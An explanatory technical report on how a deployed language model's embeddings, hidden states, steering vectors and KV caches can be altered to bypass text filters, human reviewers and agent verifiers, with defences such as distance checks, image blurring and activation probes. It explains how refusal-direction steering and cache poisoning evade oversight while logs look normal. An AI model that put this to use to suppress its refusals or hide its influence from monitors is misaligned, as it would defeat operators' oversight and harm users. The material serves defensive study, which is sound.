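# Detecting Adversarial Manipulation of Internal Representations in Deployed AI Pipelines

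## How a deployed model processes text as vectors, and where they can be altered

A language model cannot compute on words, so it converts each piece of its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It transforms these vectors many times, then converts the result back into text. The intermediate vectors are the model's internal representations. Adversarial manipulation of internal representations means deliberately altering these vectors to change what the model does.

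Most familiar attacks on language models work through the text. A jailbreak prompt is worded to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, and an injected instruction sits in a web page or document that the model processes on someone's behalf. A person who reads the input may spot these instruction-level attacks. In representation-level manipulation, the attacker changes the vectors, either directly or through an image, a cache or a model file. This does not depend on readable instructions, and the surrounding text can look ordinary.

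This is awkward for defenders because most safeguards work on text. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which overseers can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, its outputs and other available evidence. Actions and outputs are mostly text, but internal representations are part of the other evidence, which a provider has to collect deliberately. Some providers now do this. The monitoring system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with activation probes, small classifiers that score a model's internal vectors.

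### One request, from text to vectors and back

Suppose a user attaches a photograph and asks, "What's in this image?" The example comes from vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a page in the manual of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on servers. The request passes through these stages:

| Stage | What the stage handles | Readable text? |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The typed question and the image file | Yes |
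| Tokenizer | Token numbers | Yes, after a look-up, except where the image goes |
| Embedding look-up and image encoder | One vector per token | No |
| Layers | Hidden states | No |
| KV cache | Stored key and value vectors | No |
| Output layer and detokenizer | Token scores, then words | Yes, once the words appear |
| Output filter | The answer | Yes |
| Logs and human review | Prompts, answers, classifier results | Yes |

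The input filter is a separate classifier that scores a request for signs of abuse before the model runs. Images may get their own check. For example, OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material. Such a scan checks what an image shows, not what vectors it will produce in the model.

Next, the tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In the vLLM example, the question and its formatting become ten numbers, one of which marks the photograph. The software replaces that number with 41 placeholders that don't represent words, which makes the prompt 50 tokens long.

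An embedding is the vector that stands for a token when it enters the model. For text, the model looks up each embedding in a large learned table with one row per vocabulary entry, so token 7493 fetches row 7493. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, each row has 4,096 numbers. The photograph has no row in the table, so an image encoder, a second neural network, computes vectors from the pixels, and the server puts them where the placeholders stood. The rest of the model accepts these vectors as it does rows from the table. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a model can process embeddings that correspond to nothing in its vocabulary. An encoder can therefore supply vectors that lie between the table's rows, or far from them, and that no one could produce by typing text.

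The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 28 in the small model Qwen 2.5 7B and 80 in Llama 3 70B. Each layer has two parts, as *FailSafe* (2025) explains in its background section. The attention part adds information from other positions to the vector at each position, and the feed-forward part then processes each position separately. A layer's output vector at a position is called a hidden state, or activation. By the later layers, the hidden state at the end of the prompt reflects the whole request, including the photograph, so detectors often measure it.

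Attention needs two more vectors per token, a key and a value. Agrawal and Mayer (2026), in *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving*, give the arithmetic in simplified form. Let X hold the vectors of the prompt, one row per token. Within a layer the model computes

K = X·W_K and V = X·W_V,

where W_K and W_V are learned tables of numbers. To produce each new token, the model computes a query q from the current token, compares q with every key, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

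attention output = softmax(q·Kᵀ)·V.

The keys determine how much each earlier token counts, and the values determine what it contributes. Neither changes once the model has computed it, so the server stores both in the KV cache. With the cache, the work for each new token grows in proportion to the text's length rather than to its square. Anyone who alters a stored value also affects every later token that gives that value weight, without changing the recorded prompt.

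The cache can remain in storage after the request that filled it has finished. *Tutti* (2026) points out that any later request beginning with the same prompt can reuse the same keys and values, which cuts the cost per token by up to about 90%. This technique is called prefix caching, and according to vLLM, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the services that use it.

After the last layer, an output layer turns the final hidden state into a score for every vocabulary entry. The server picks a token, adds its text to the answer, feeds the token back in as the next input, and repeats until the answer is complete. An output filter may score the answer. The records kept afterwards are mostly text. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Its servers may also hold encrypted key and value vectors for up to 24 hours.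 At Microsoft, authorised employees may assess flagged prompts and answers. An investigator who opens a case in the second week after an exchange is therefore likely to have the text but not the vectors. For customers with OpenAI's "Zero Data Retention" arrangement, the monitoring logs generally leave out the text too.

### How a direction can stand for a property

Altering vectors can do more than crudely sabotage a model, because the numbers in them follow a pattern. Training arranges hidden states so that requests with something in common tend to lie near each other, and for some properties a single direction captures much of this arrangement.

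The standard example is the refusal direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) defines it in the common way, as the average hidden state of prompts that the model refused minus the average hidden state of prompts that it did not refuse.

A toy model with two numbers per hidden state, instead of thousands, illustrates how this works. In this model, the hidden states of refused requests average (5, 3) and those of answered requests average (1, 0). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the direction scaled to length one is (0.8, 0.6). A request's score is its position along this direction, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The refused average scores 5 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5.8, and the answered average scores 0.8. The toy model refuses any request that scores above the midpoint, 3.3. A harmful request with hidden state (6, 2) scores 6.0, so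 the model refuses it.

A steering vector is a vector which, added to hidden states, pushes the model towards a behaviour or concept. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, write the operation as

H′ = H + αv,

where H is the hidden state, v the steering vector and α its strength. In the toy, let v be the refusal direction and α be −5. The request at (6, 2) moves to (2, −1), its score falls to 1.0, and the model answers. Measured at right angles to the refusal direction, the request has not moved at all: it sits at −2.0 before and after. In a real model those other directions carry nearly everything else, including what the request is about. The model can thus answer the question the user actually asked, and the question in the log reads the same as ever. The opposite push works too. With α at +5, a harmless request at (2, 0) moves to (6, 3), its score rises from 1.6 to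 6.6, and the model turns it away.

Researchers developed steering and use it to adjust a model's style, bring out hidden behaviours and run safety tests. An intruder can attack a model with the same vector addition, so the arithmetic alone does not show whether a change is legitimate or an attack.

Much of the toy example carries over to real models, with complications. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, recounts that Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing one direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests and that adding it caused refusal of harmless ones. Wollschläger and colleagues then found in 2025 that whole families of directions can have these effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found them distinct. The directions for refusals on safety or policy grounds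 were closer to one another than to those for refusals due to lack of ability or an unclear question. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much. A defender who monitors only one direction may therefore miss a change along another that has the same effect.

*Minionese* also describes a more encouraging result from Zhao and colleagues (2025), who separated a direction for harmfulness from the direction for refusal. When jailbreaks suppressed the refusal, the hidden states could still represent the request as harmful, and a detector could pick that up. But those attacks were made through text, and someone who can edit the vectors directly might shift them along both directions at once.

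### Who can reach the vectors

Attackers differ in what they can access, and a defence suited to one may be useless against another. *MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test of detection across 40 published attacks, divides attackers into those who only send queries, those who plant records in a document store or memory, and those who tamper with training data or model files before deployment. Four positions matter most for the vectors.

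| Who | What they can alter | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Embeddings, through an image or audio file, or directly where the API accepts them | The operator must switch these inputs on |
| Another tenant of a shared cache | Cached keys and values that someone else's request may reuse | Strict matching of cache entries; separation of tenants |
| Supplier of a model file or adapter | The weights, and through them every later vector | Checks before loading |
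| Insider or intruder on the inference server | Hidden states, the KV cache, the weights | Network isolation and access control |

An ordinary user can influence embeddings without special access, simply by uploading a picture. According to NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal*, operators of the company's serving system Dynamo must explicitly enable image and audio input, as a guard against media from untrusted sources. This helps a text-only service, but not a product built to answer questions about photographs, which must enable image input to work.

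Some servers also accept embeddings directly. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* presents this as a privacy feature because customers can convert sensitive text into vectors before sending it. Such a request skips the tokenizer and the embedding look-up and goes straight to the layers. If it also includes a text prompt, the server ignores the text, so a filter that checks only the text field would miss the input the model processes. Both Dynamo and vLLM leave the feature off by default, and vLLM advises operators to enable it only for trusted users.

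A tenant of a shared cache has less opportunity to tamper with it. vLLM identifies each cached block by a hash (a short fingerprint) of its tokens and everything before them, and adds a hash of the image if there is one. Operators can also mix in a "salt", a secret value that keeps one group's entries separate from another's. When this works, a tenant can fill the cache only with what the model computed for that tenant's own prompt. The tenant can do harm only if the matching fails and the server treats two different inputs as the same. Earlier versions of vLLM did not rule this out. Since version 0.11, vLLM has used SHA-256 by default, a cryptographic hash that makes such collisions impractical to find.

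Model suppliers can alter more than anyone else outside the server because the model file they provide contains the embedding table and the weights of every layer. A change to that file affects every request and requires no further access. An adapter, a small file that modifies a model's weights, gives similar power, and vLLM's *Security* advises against letting untrusted clients load one while the server is running.

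The last row covers people who already have access to the system, authorized or not. Large models run across several machines, which pass keys and values to one another. In vLLM this traffic is insecure by default, so operators have to isolate the network. The server's API key also doesn't protect every function. One unprotected function replaces the model's weights, and operators have to block it by other means. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-47277*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, a service for moving the KV cache between machines in versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 was open to more of the network than its developers had intended. Attackers could use the flaw to take control of the server, according to the related entry, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*. The flaw affected only deployments with one particular cache-transfer setup.

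An intruder with full control of the server can rewrite the answers without altering any vectors. The row matters for partial access, such as a connection to the cache traffic or permission to load adapters, where changing the model's behaviour may be the most the intruder can do. Full control also defeats the detectors, because the attacker can make a monitor on that machine report anything. Guo and colleagues list the serving software and the code that extracts hidden states among the components that must be trustworthy for their detector to work.

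### How to measure a detector

Most detectors output a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system flags the input. The detection rate is the share of attacks flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs flagged.

Suppose a detector gives four attacks the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and gives five harmless requests 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags three of the four attacks and one of the five harmless requests, so its detection rate is 75% and its false-positive rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 eliminates the false positive but lowers the detection rate to 50%. Either rate means little alone, since a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

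The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes the whole trade-off in one number. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counting half. The example has 4 attacks and 5 harmless requests, which make 20 pairs. The attacks at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all five harmless requests, the one at 0.6 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than three. The attack therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

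AUROC is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to running one, because it averages over thresholds that would raise too many false alarms for a busy service. Attacks are rare, so even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms for each attack caught. Guo and colleagues report that their detector caught 81.1% of attack runs at a false-positive rate of 0.70%. The attacks were of kinds held out from its training, and the attackers did not try to evade it. At those rates, if 100 of a million requests were attacks, the detector would catch about 81 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms. A team that checked every flag by hand would review about 87 conversations for each attack it found.

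## Why small changes to vectors escape filters and reviewers

A text filter misses changes to a model's vectors because they happen after the text has become numbers. Attackers can also avoid the drastic changes that tend to produce visibly damaged answers. Each vector has thousands of coordinates, so tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large effect.

### Why the filter's verdict stays the same

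Let x be the tokens of a request. An input filter computes a verdict F(x) from the tokens alone. The model looks up their embeddings E(x) and computes an answer M(E(x)). If an attacker adds a change δ to the embeddings, the answer becomes M(E(x) + δ), but the verdict is still F(x). Even a filter that caught every known jailbreak would give the altered request the same verdict as the original. Changes to hidden states or cached values escape the filter for the same reason, and a reviewer who has only the logged prompt can't detect any of these changes.

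An input filter checks only the request, so changing the model's vectors doesn't change the filter's verdict. If someone asks for help with a crime while an accomplice on the server suppresses the model's refusal, a good input filter still flags the request because it mentions the crime, but it misses the tampering. Input filters are therefore least useful when the request itself is innocent, as when a customer asks an ordinary question and an attacker wants that customer to get a bad answer.

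Images are a partial exception because the pixels that carry the attack pass through the input filter. A filter could in principle detect something odd in them, but ordinary scans for prohibited content aren't designed to.

A reviewer with access to the hidden states might try to translate them back into text, but this fails when a steering vector has been added. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so its prompts can produce only a finite set of hidden states in a continuous space. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves, under standard assumptions about the model's arithmetic, that adding a steering vector almost surely moves a hidden state to a point that no prompt can reach. Someone could choose a vector that moves the state exactly onto another prompt's state at one position, but the match would almost surely break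 at the next token.

They also tested this on three small models with a method that recovers a prompt from its hidden states, one token at a time. The method recovered the prompts from unaltered states but failed at the first token every time on steered states. When the researchers accepted the nearest token instead of requiring an exact match, they mostly got the original, clean prompt back. A reviewer who did the same could wrongly conclude that nobody had interfered. The distance between the steered state and the nearest natural one is a better clue, and it was large in these tests.

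Reviewers face the same difficulty when AI agents work together. In a latent handoff, one agent sends another a message as vectors instead of text. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) points out that an auditor with only the transcript can check the receiving agent's final action, but not the hidden message that influenced it. Brito and Baquero built such a system in *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026). Several "specialist" agents each hold part of the evidence for a question, and each sends a coordinator its KV cache and a short written statement. A verifier checks the statements and can reject a specialist, but it never examines the caches, which averaged about 279 MB per question. An attacker who alters only the cache therefore gets past the verifier.

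Handoffs can also undermine defences that developers have trained into a model. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026) considers Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to ignore instructions in material marked as untrusted. On its own benchmarks, this training brings the success rate of injected instructions close to zero. The defence depends on the model processing the untrusted material itself. If a helper agent instead processes a web page and returns only its cache, the main agent has no marked text to distrust, and an instruction typed into the page reaches it as vectors rather than readable text. The attacker needs no access to any vectors and no knowledge of the models.

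### How tiny changes add up

The effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose that a decision depends on a score along a direction u, as in the toy model of refusal, but with n coordinates instead of two. A change d to the hidden state moves the score by

u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + … + uₙdₙ.

Take 4,096 coordinates, the number in Llama-3.1-8B, and scale u to length one. With so many coordinates, each one must be small. For a typical direction they average about 0.0125 in size, ignoring sign. Now change every coordinate of the hidden state by 0.01, either up or down. The length of the whole change is √4,096 × 0.01 = 0.64, whichever signs the attacker picks. The effect on the score, however, depends almost entirely on the signs:

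| How the signs are chosen | What happens to the 4,096 products | Shift in the score |
|---|---|---|
| To match the signs of u | All are positive and add up: 4,096 × 0.01 × 0.0125 | About 0.51 |
| At random | About half are negative, and they nearly cancel | About 0.01, up or down |

The aimed change is no larger than the random one in any coordinate, but it moves the score about 50 times as far. A check that measures only the size of a change could not distinguish them.

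A shift of 0.51 changes the outcome only for requests close to the threshold. The toy model's threshold is 3.3, so if an aimed change moved a request from 3.6 to about 3.1, the model would answer it. A request at 6.0 would drop to about 5.5, and the model would still refuse.

Aiming works better in vectors with more coordinates. With 8,192 coordinates and the same change of 0.01 to each, the aimed shift grows to about 0.72, while the random shift stays at about 0.01. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy first made this argument about images, where each pixel is a coordinate, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They changed an image classifier's label for a photograph by altering each pixel by no more than the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can store.

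A model that copes well with random noise may still be vulnerable to an attacker who knows which changes cause errors, so testing with random noise alone can overstate its resilience. In the same work, an unprotected network misclassified 89.4% of the attack images. Training on images with random noise of the same size made little difference, with an error rate of 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise. Training on images with changes chosen to cause errors reduced the rate to 17.9%.

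### Evidence from language models

Experiments on language models also find that the direction of a change matters more than its size. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions that the model Qwen3-32B answered correctly at first but got wrong after rewording. For 27 of these failures, they nudged the model's internal state back towards the one that the original wording had produced, which restored the right answer in 13 cases. None of 108 nudges of the same size in random directions did so.

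The useful direction varied from case to case. When the researchers reordered the answer options, 28 of the 32 harmful rewordings caused errors in only one of four orders. An earlier version of the correction had shown no clear benefit across all questions, including those the model already got right. The study therefore supports the importance of direction, but it doesn't identify a single direction that an attacker could always use or a defender could always monitor.

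*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) tested how much a hidden state's effect depends on its direction. It started with about 65,000 successful transplants of a hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems, then gradually turned each transplanted vector away from its original direction while keeping its length fixed. The success rate fell steadily, reaching 20.7% when the direction was fully random, so most but not all of the effect came from the direction.

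Overlap with the refusal direction is especially important for safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports tests on six models steered towards traits with no obvious link to safety. Steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%, and adding simple jailbreak prompts raised it to 80%. Other vectors made models safer. The effect correlated with how much each vector overlapped with the refusal direction, so a vector's label is a poor guide to its safety.

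*Steering Externalities* (2026) suggests that well-meant steering can move the hidden states of harmful requests towards the region where harmless requests usually lie. The model may still refuse the harmful requests, but with less margin, so a weaker attack can succeed. An operator who steers a model to adjust its tone can therefore weaken its refusals without intending to, and should measure refusal again after adding the vector.

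### Comparison with attacks through readable instructions

Representation-level manipulation is harder to notice than an instruction-level attack, but it is usually harder to carry out as well.

| | Instruction-level attack | Representation-level manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Ability to send text, or to place text where the model will process it | Usually write access to vectors, a cache or a model file; for an image, usually a copy of the model to prepare it on |
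| Trace left in logs | The attack's own wording | An ordinary prompt and the answer, plus the image if the operator keeps it |
| Filters that can catch it | Input and output filters | Output filters, if the answer is recognisably harmful |
| Transfer between models | Often works on other models | Rarely works on other models, except close relatives |
| What a reviewer would notice | Strange or manipulative wording | Often nothing; sometimes an answer that doesn't suit the question |

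Transfer differs because two models trained on similar data learn to respond to text in similar ways but arrange their internal vectors differently. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two networks that give identical answers to every input, where the second network's vectors are a randomly rotated version of the first's. Any attack through the input works equally well on both, but an attack on the first network's vectors usually fails on the second because the rotation has changed which direction matters.

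The researchers calculated how much of the effect carries over. If the vectors have H coordinates, the expected size of the remaining effect, as a share of the original, is about

√(2 / (πH)).

For H = 4,096 this is 0.012, or 1.2%, and that remainder is as likely to push the second network the wrong way as the right way. A direction aimed at one model therefore works little better on another than a random direction would. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of aimed and random signs.

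Their experiments with real models mostly agreed. Attacks prepared on the embeddings of one language model overwhelmingly failed on others with vectors of the same length. Text attacks on models that handle both text and images did much better, with success rates on new models ranging from 0% to 100%.

Gupta and colleagues found that attacks on vectors sometimes transferred between models whose internal arrangements were closely aligned. *VISOR++* (2025), a study of images that imitate steering vectors, reports weak transfer to models the images were not designed for. A model and its fine-tuned versions are likely to be especially close. In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, Meta-SecAlign could use caches from the model it was based on without conversion and remained accurate. Private weights may therefore not protect a company that runs a fine-tuned version of a public model, since an attacker can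 practise on the public original.

### When the output gives the attack away

An output filter can still catch harmful answers caused by altered vectors, such as instructions for a crime, because they appear as ordinary text. In *Embedding Poisoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suppressed refusal in six open models by tampering with a model file, leaving the weights and prompt text unchanged. However, they counted an attack as successful only when text classifiers recognised the answer as harmful, so an output filter using those classifiers would have flagged every successful attack.

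Filters and reviewers are most likely to miss a change to a model's vectors when the resulting answer is wrong or biased but well formed. Suppose a purchasing department asks a model to compare two bids, and an attacker has altered the model's vectors so that it favours one supplier. The model recommends that supplier and gives fluent reasons. The prompt is harmless, and the answer contains nothing that an abuse filter would look for. A reviewer would have to compare the bids again to find the error. Running the logged prompt on a clean copy of the model might help, but models' answers often vary between runs anyway, so one different recommendation would be weak evidence of tampering.

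*SteeringFrames* (Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari, 2026) found that an image with a specially prepared border can make a model give plausible wrong answers. Researchers have also used a dishonest agent's handoff to lead another agent to an answer chosen by the attacker. The usual text safeguards offer little protection in these cases because they look for harmful content, and these answers are only incorrect.

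### How much access an attacker needs

Most direct ways to reach a model's vectors require privileged access. Brito and Baquero distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, an attacker controls only what an agent writes. At the next, the attacker can overwrite the agent's hidden states. At the highest, the attacker can also use a copy of the model to work out which changes would do the most damage. A customer typing into a chat window has none of these powers over the provider's servers.

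*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) noted that researchers typically ignored attacks on embeddings because hosted models usually accepted only text. It presented these attacks as a threat to models with open weights. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea further, again assuming an attacker with full access to the model. Servers such as vLLM can now accept embeddings from users if the operator allows it, so hosted models are no longer always limited to text.

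Mishra and colleagues still warn against treating a successful steering experiment as proof that ordinary users could do the same. A model may be easy to steer from inside and hard to manipulate through prompts. They compared steering with a simple text attack that forces the opening of the model's answer, using 572 harmful requests and counting any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success:

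| Model | No attack | Forced opening | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with extra safety training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

For the first two models, an attacker would gain little from steering, because the text attack works almost as well and needs far less access. The third model had gone through latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's hidden states during training so that it learns to resist. It withstood the text attack completely, but steering still worked on 91% of requests. As providers get better at blocking text attacks, the vectors could become a more attractive target for anyone who can reach them. The test counted how often the models failed to refuse, not how often they gave useful harmful answers, so it may overstate the danger for all three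 models.

### Why some small changes fail

The example of aimed and random signs shows how a small change can shift a score at one point in the model, but not what later layers will do with that shift. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave in a largely linear way, so that effects add up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this for image classifiers, because it found that the networks were markedly less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. Addition explains how an attacker can build up a large shift, but the effect of that shift on later layers has to be measured.

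In language models, later layers often absorb small disturbances. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions of hidden-state space within which a small change barely affects the output, so an attacker whose change stays within one region achieves almost nothing. At the boundary between two regions, an equally small change can affect the output a great deal. These boundaries become sharper with more training and in larger models.

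In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated hidden states by different angles, without changing their length, and measured the effect later in the model. Small rotations had little effect. The angle needed for a large effect depended on the direction, and it was smaller for directions that represented a single concept, such as gender or wealth, than for mixtures of two concepts.

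To describe this, they fitted a curve with an exponent p. Let a and b be the amounts of movement along two directions, each measured as a fraction of what it would take to set off a reaction along that direction alone. The model reacts when

aᵖ + bᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, only the overall size of the movement matters, and a mixture works as well as a pure direction. The measured value was about 2 for random directions and, across six models, about 2.3 for concept directions. At 2.3, an even mixture of two concepts has to move about 5% further than a pure direction would. This difference is small but consistent, and it fits the idea that models correct meaningless noise while letting meaningful signals through. That would give some protection against accidental corruption, but less against an attacker who uses a meaningful direction.

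In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question. Weak steering had little effect, and strong steering made the answers incoherent, which a reviewer would notice. At intermediate strengths, the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, sometimes recovered by itself. In one case it began answering a question about probability by discussing body positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the subject.

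Such recoveries occurred in 3.8% of steered trials with that model and in less than 1% with the others. Without steering, the models made no such restarts in 7,892 trials on the same questions. A sudden restart in a log could therefore indicate interference, but nearly all steered conversations would lack one. Restarts may be even rarer when the attacker stays on topic and changes only the conclusion.

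Changes to a cache can fail too. Brito and Baquero found that reversing the sign of an agent's cached state, which leaves its size unchanged, did little harm. Overwriting only part of a cache may also fail to change the answer. But defenders can't rely on such failures, because an attacker with a copy of the model can test changes in private and use only those that work.

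## Checking embeddings, images and model files that come from outside

An operator can inspect outside material before the model processes it. These checks can confirm that an input has the right form or that a file comes from a known publisher. They are much worse at determining what the input will do to the model, because harmful and harmless vectors both consist of ordinary numbers.

### Embeddings sent by users

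Customers send embeddings to vLLM as a table of numbers with one row per token, each row as long as the model's own embeddings. vLLM accepts these tables through its chat and completions interfaces. In the chat interface, a table can appear in any message, mixed with text, and the server adds the markers that separate the system, user and assistant turns. In the completions interface, the server adds nothing, so the table must contain the whole prompt. An operator who relies on a system prompt to set rules can't assume that such a request includes it.

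Servers check the form of the embeddings they receive. According to NVIDIA, Dynamo requires a properly encoded table between 100 bytes and 10 MB, in PyTorch format (PyTorch is the library vLLM is built on), with rows of the right length for the model. The example request in NVIDIA's manual meets these conditions with ten rows of random numbers. These rows don't correspond to any text, but the server still runs the model on them.

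Three flaws in vLLM show that even these checks of form have been hard to get right. All three involve sparse tables, which save space by listing only the non-zero entries and their positions. The server expands a sparse table to full size before using it. If a ten-row table lists an entry for row 900, the server may write that entry into memory that belongs to something else. PyTorch can check the positions, but by default it skips this step to save time.

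| Flaw | Published | Affected versions | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-62164 | November 2025 | 0.10.2 to before 0.11.1 | The server didn't check positions | Feature off by default |
| CVE-2026-56340 | June 2026 | 0.10.2 to before 0.13.0 | The check was still missing when an operator turned the feature on | Upgrade to 0.13.0 |
| CVE-2026-73557 | August 2026 | 0.20.2rc0 to before 0.26.0 | Tables loaded at the same time could defeat the check | Upgrade to 0.26.0 |

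The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) warns in *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* that the first flaw could crash the server and might let an attacker run code on it. The server was already loading tables in PyTorch's restricted mode, which limits what a file can do when a program opens it. But that mode also skipped the position check, according to the copy of vLLM's advisory in Miggo's *CVE-2025-62164*. In January 2026, vLLM's developers acknowledged in a further advisory, OSV's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164*, that turning the feature off by default had not fixed the underlying problem.

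The repair introduced the third flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026) explains that the position check was a setting shared by the whole server process. The software turned it on, loaded a table, then restored the earlier setting. When two tables loaded at once, the first to finish could turn the check off while the other was still loading. The entry rates the flaw's severity as medium, at 6.3 out of 10.

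These flaws endanger the server rather than the model's outputs directly, but an intruder who can run code on the server can alter any vector on it. An operator who needs the feature should therefore run version 0.26.0 or later and still limit the feature to trusted users. vLLM also caps the expanded size of a table at 2 GiB, because a file of a few hundred bytes can declare a table of hundreds of GiB and exhaust the server's memory.

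### Comparing embeddings with real tokens

A perfectly well-formed table can still contain vectors that no text would produce. To find them, a server can compare each incoming vector x with every row e of the model's embedding table and measure the distance to the nearest one:

d(x) = min ‖x − e‖.

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers and that the vocabulary has two tokens, "cat" at (2, 0) and "dog" at (0, 2).

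| Incoming vector | Nearest token | Distance | What it could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | cat | 0 | Ordinary text |
| (1.9, 0.1) | cat | 0.14 | A slightly altered "cat" |
| (1, 1) | cat and dog equally | 1.41 | Something between two words |
| (4, 0) | cat | 2 | A vector twice as long as any real one |

Yuan and colleagues proposed a version of this test as a defence against tampered embeddings but did not try it. Their version finds the nearest token by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. By that measure (4, 0) matches "cat" perfectly, so a server should also check the distance.

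If a customer looked up ordinary text in the model's own table, each vector's distance to the nearest row is zero apart from rounding. A server could reject any request with larger distances, or it could replace each vector with the nearest row. Replacement removes small alterations and turns the request back into readable tokens that a text filter can check. Either approach would limit the attacker to attacks that can be made through text. Sending embeddings also has limited privacy benefit, since anyone who has the model's table can recover text converted with it.

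But some honest customers would fail the test. NVIDIA recommends embeddings for customers who use their own embedding models or modify vectors before sending them. Others use soft prompts, which are vectors trained to make a model perform a particular task. Training can move these vectors anywhere in the space, including far from real tokens.

Researchers disagree about how much the nearest tokens reveal about a soft prompt. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) found that the five tokens nearest to a trained vector tended to be closely related words, sometimes including the correct labels for the task. But according to *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026), Khashabi and colleagues showed in 2022 that the nearest tokens are often misleading and sometimes contradict the task. Later work found that soft prompts occupy different regions from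 natural language.

There are exceptions. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts for a model that finds objects in images, then replaced each trained vector with its nearest text token or image patch, and most of the benefit remained. Replacement might therefore preserve some useful soft prompts, but an operator would have to test each one.

The distance test thus detects vectors that did not come from text, whether or not anyone meant harm. An operator with a few known customers could approve each of their soft prompts, record its hash, and reject any other vector that isn't in the embedding table. That would be much harder for a public service whose customers keep training new soft prompts.

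### Images and audio

Images can't be checked against a vocabulary, because almost any arrangement of pixels is valid and two photographs of the same cat produce different vectors. By default, vLLM limits images to about 179 million pixels and audio to ten minutes. These limits protect the server's memory but not the model's behaviour.

Defenders can instead alter every image or recording slightly before the model processes it. Many attacks depend on a pattern of small increases and decreases in the input values that matches a particular direction in the model. Compression and blurring remove fine detail, which can disrupt this pattern while leaving the subject recognisable.

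Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari's prepared image borders illustrate both the promise and the cost. One border made the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B more willing to help with harmful requests, raising its score on a harmfulness scale from 0.07 to 0.39, where 1 is the worst. Blurring the image by half a pixel cut the score to 0.16 and left accuracy on ordinary image questions at 70%. But a second border, prepared to survive such treatment, still scored 0.37 after a blur of a full pixel. Bissenali and colleagues then measured what it took to suppress the sturdier border, and a similarly prepared audio clip on another model:

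| Attack | Treatment that suppressed it | Effect on accuracy with clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Image border | Blur of 1.5 pixels | Fell from 70% to 64% |
| Image border | JPEG compression at quality 10 | Fell from 70% to 60% |
| Audio clip | MP3 compression at 16 kbit/s | Fell by 3.3% |
| Audio clip | Removing sound above 2 kHz | Fell by 6.4% |
| Audio clip | Noise as strong as the recording | Fell by 9.2% |

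The image figures come from only 265 questions, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Still, an operator would take that loss on every honest request to stop a rare attack. Cropping or rescaling might work better, since the border has to line up with the way the model divides an image into patches. The operator could also leave the image unchanged and run a probe on the hidden states it produces.

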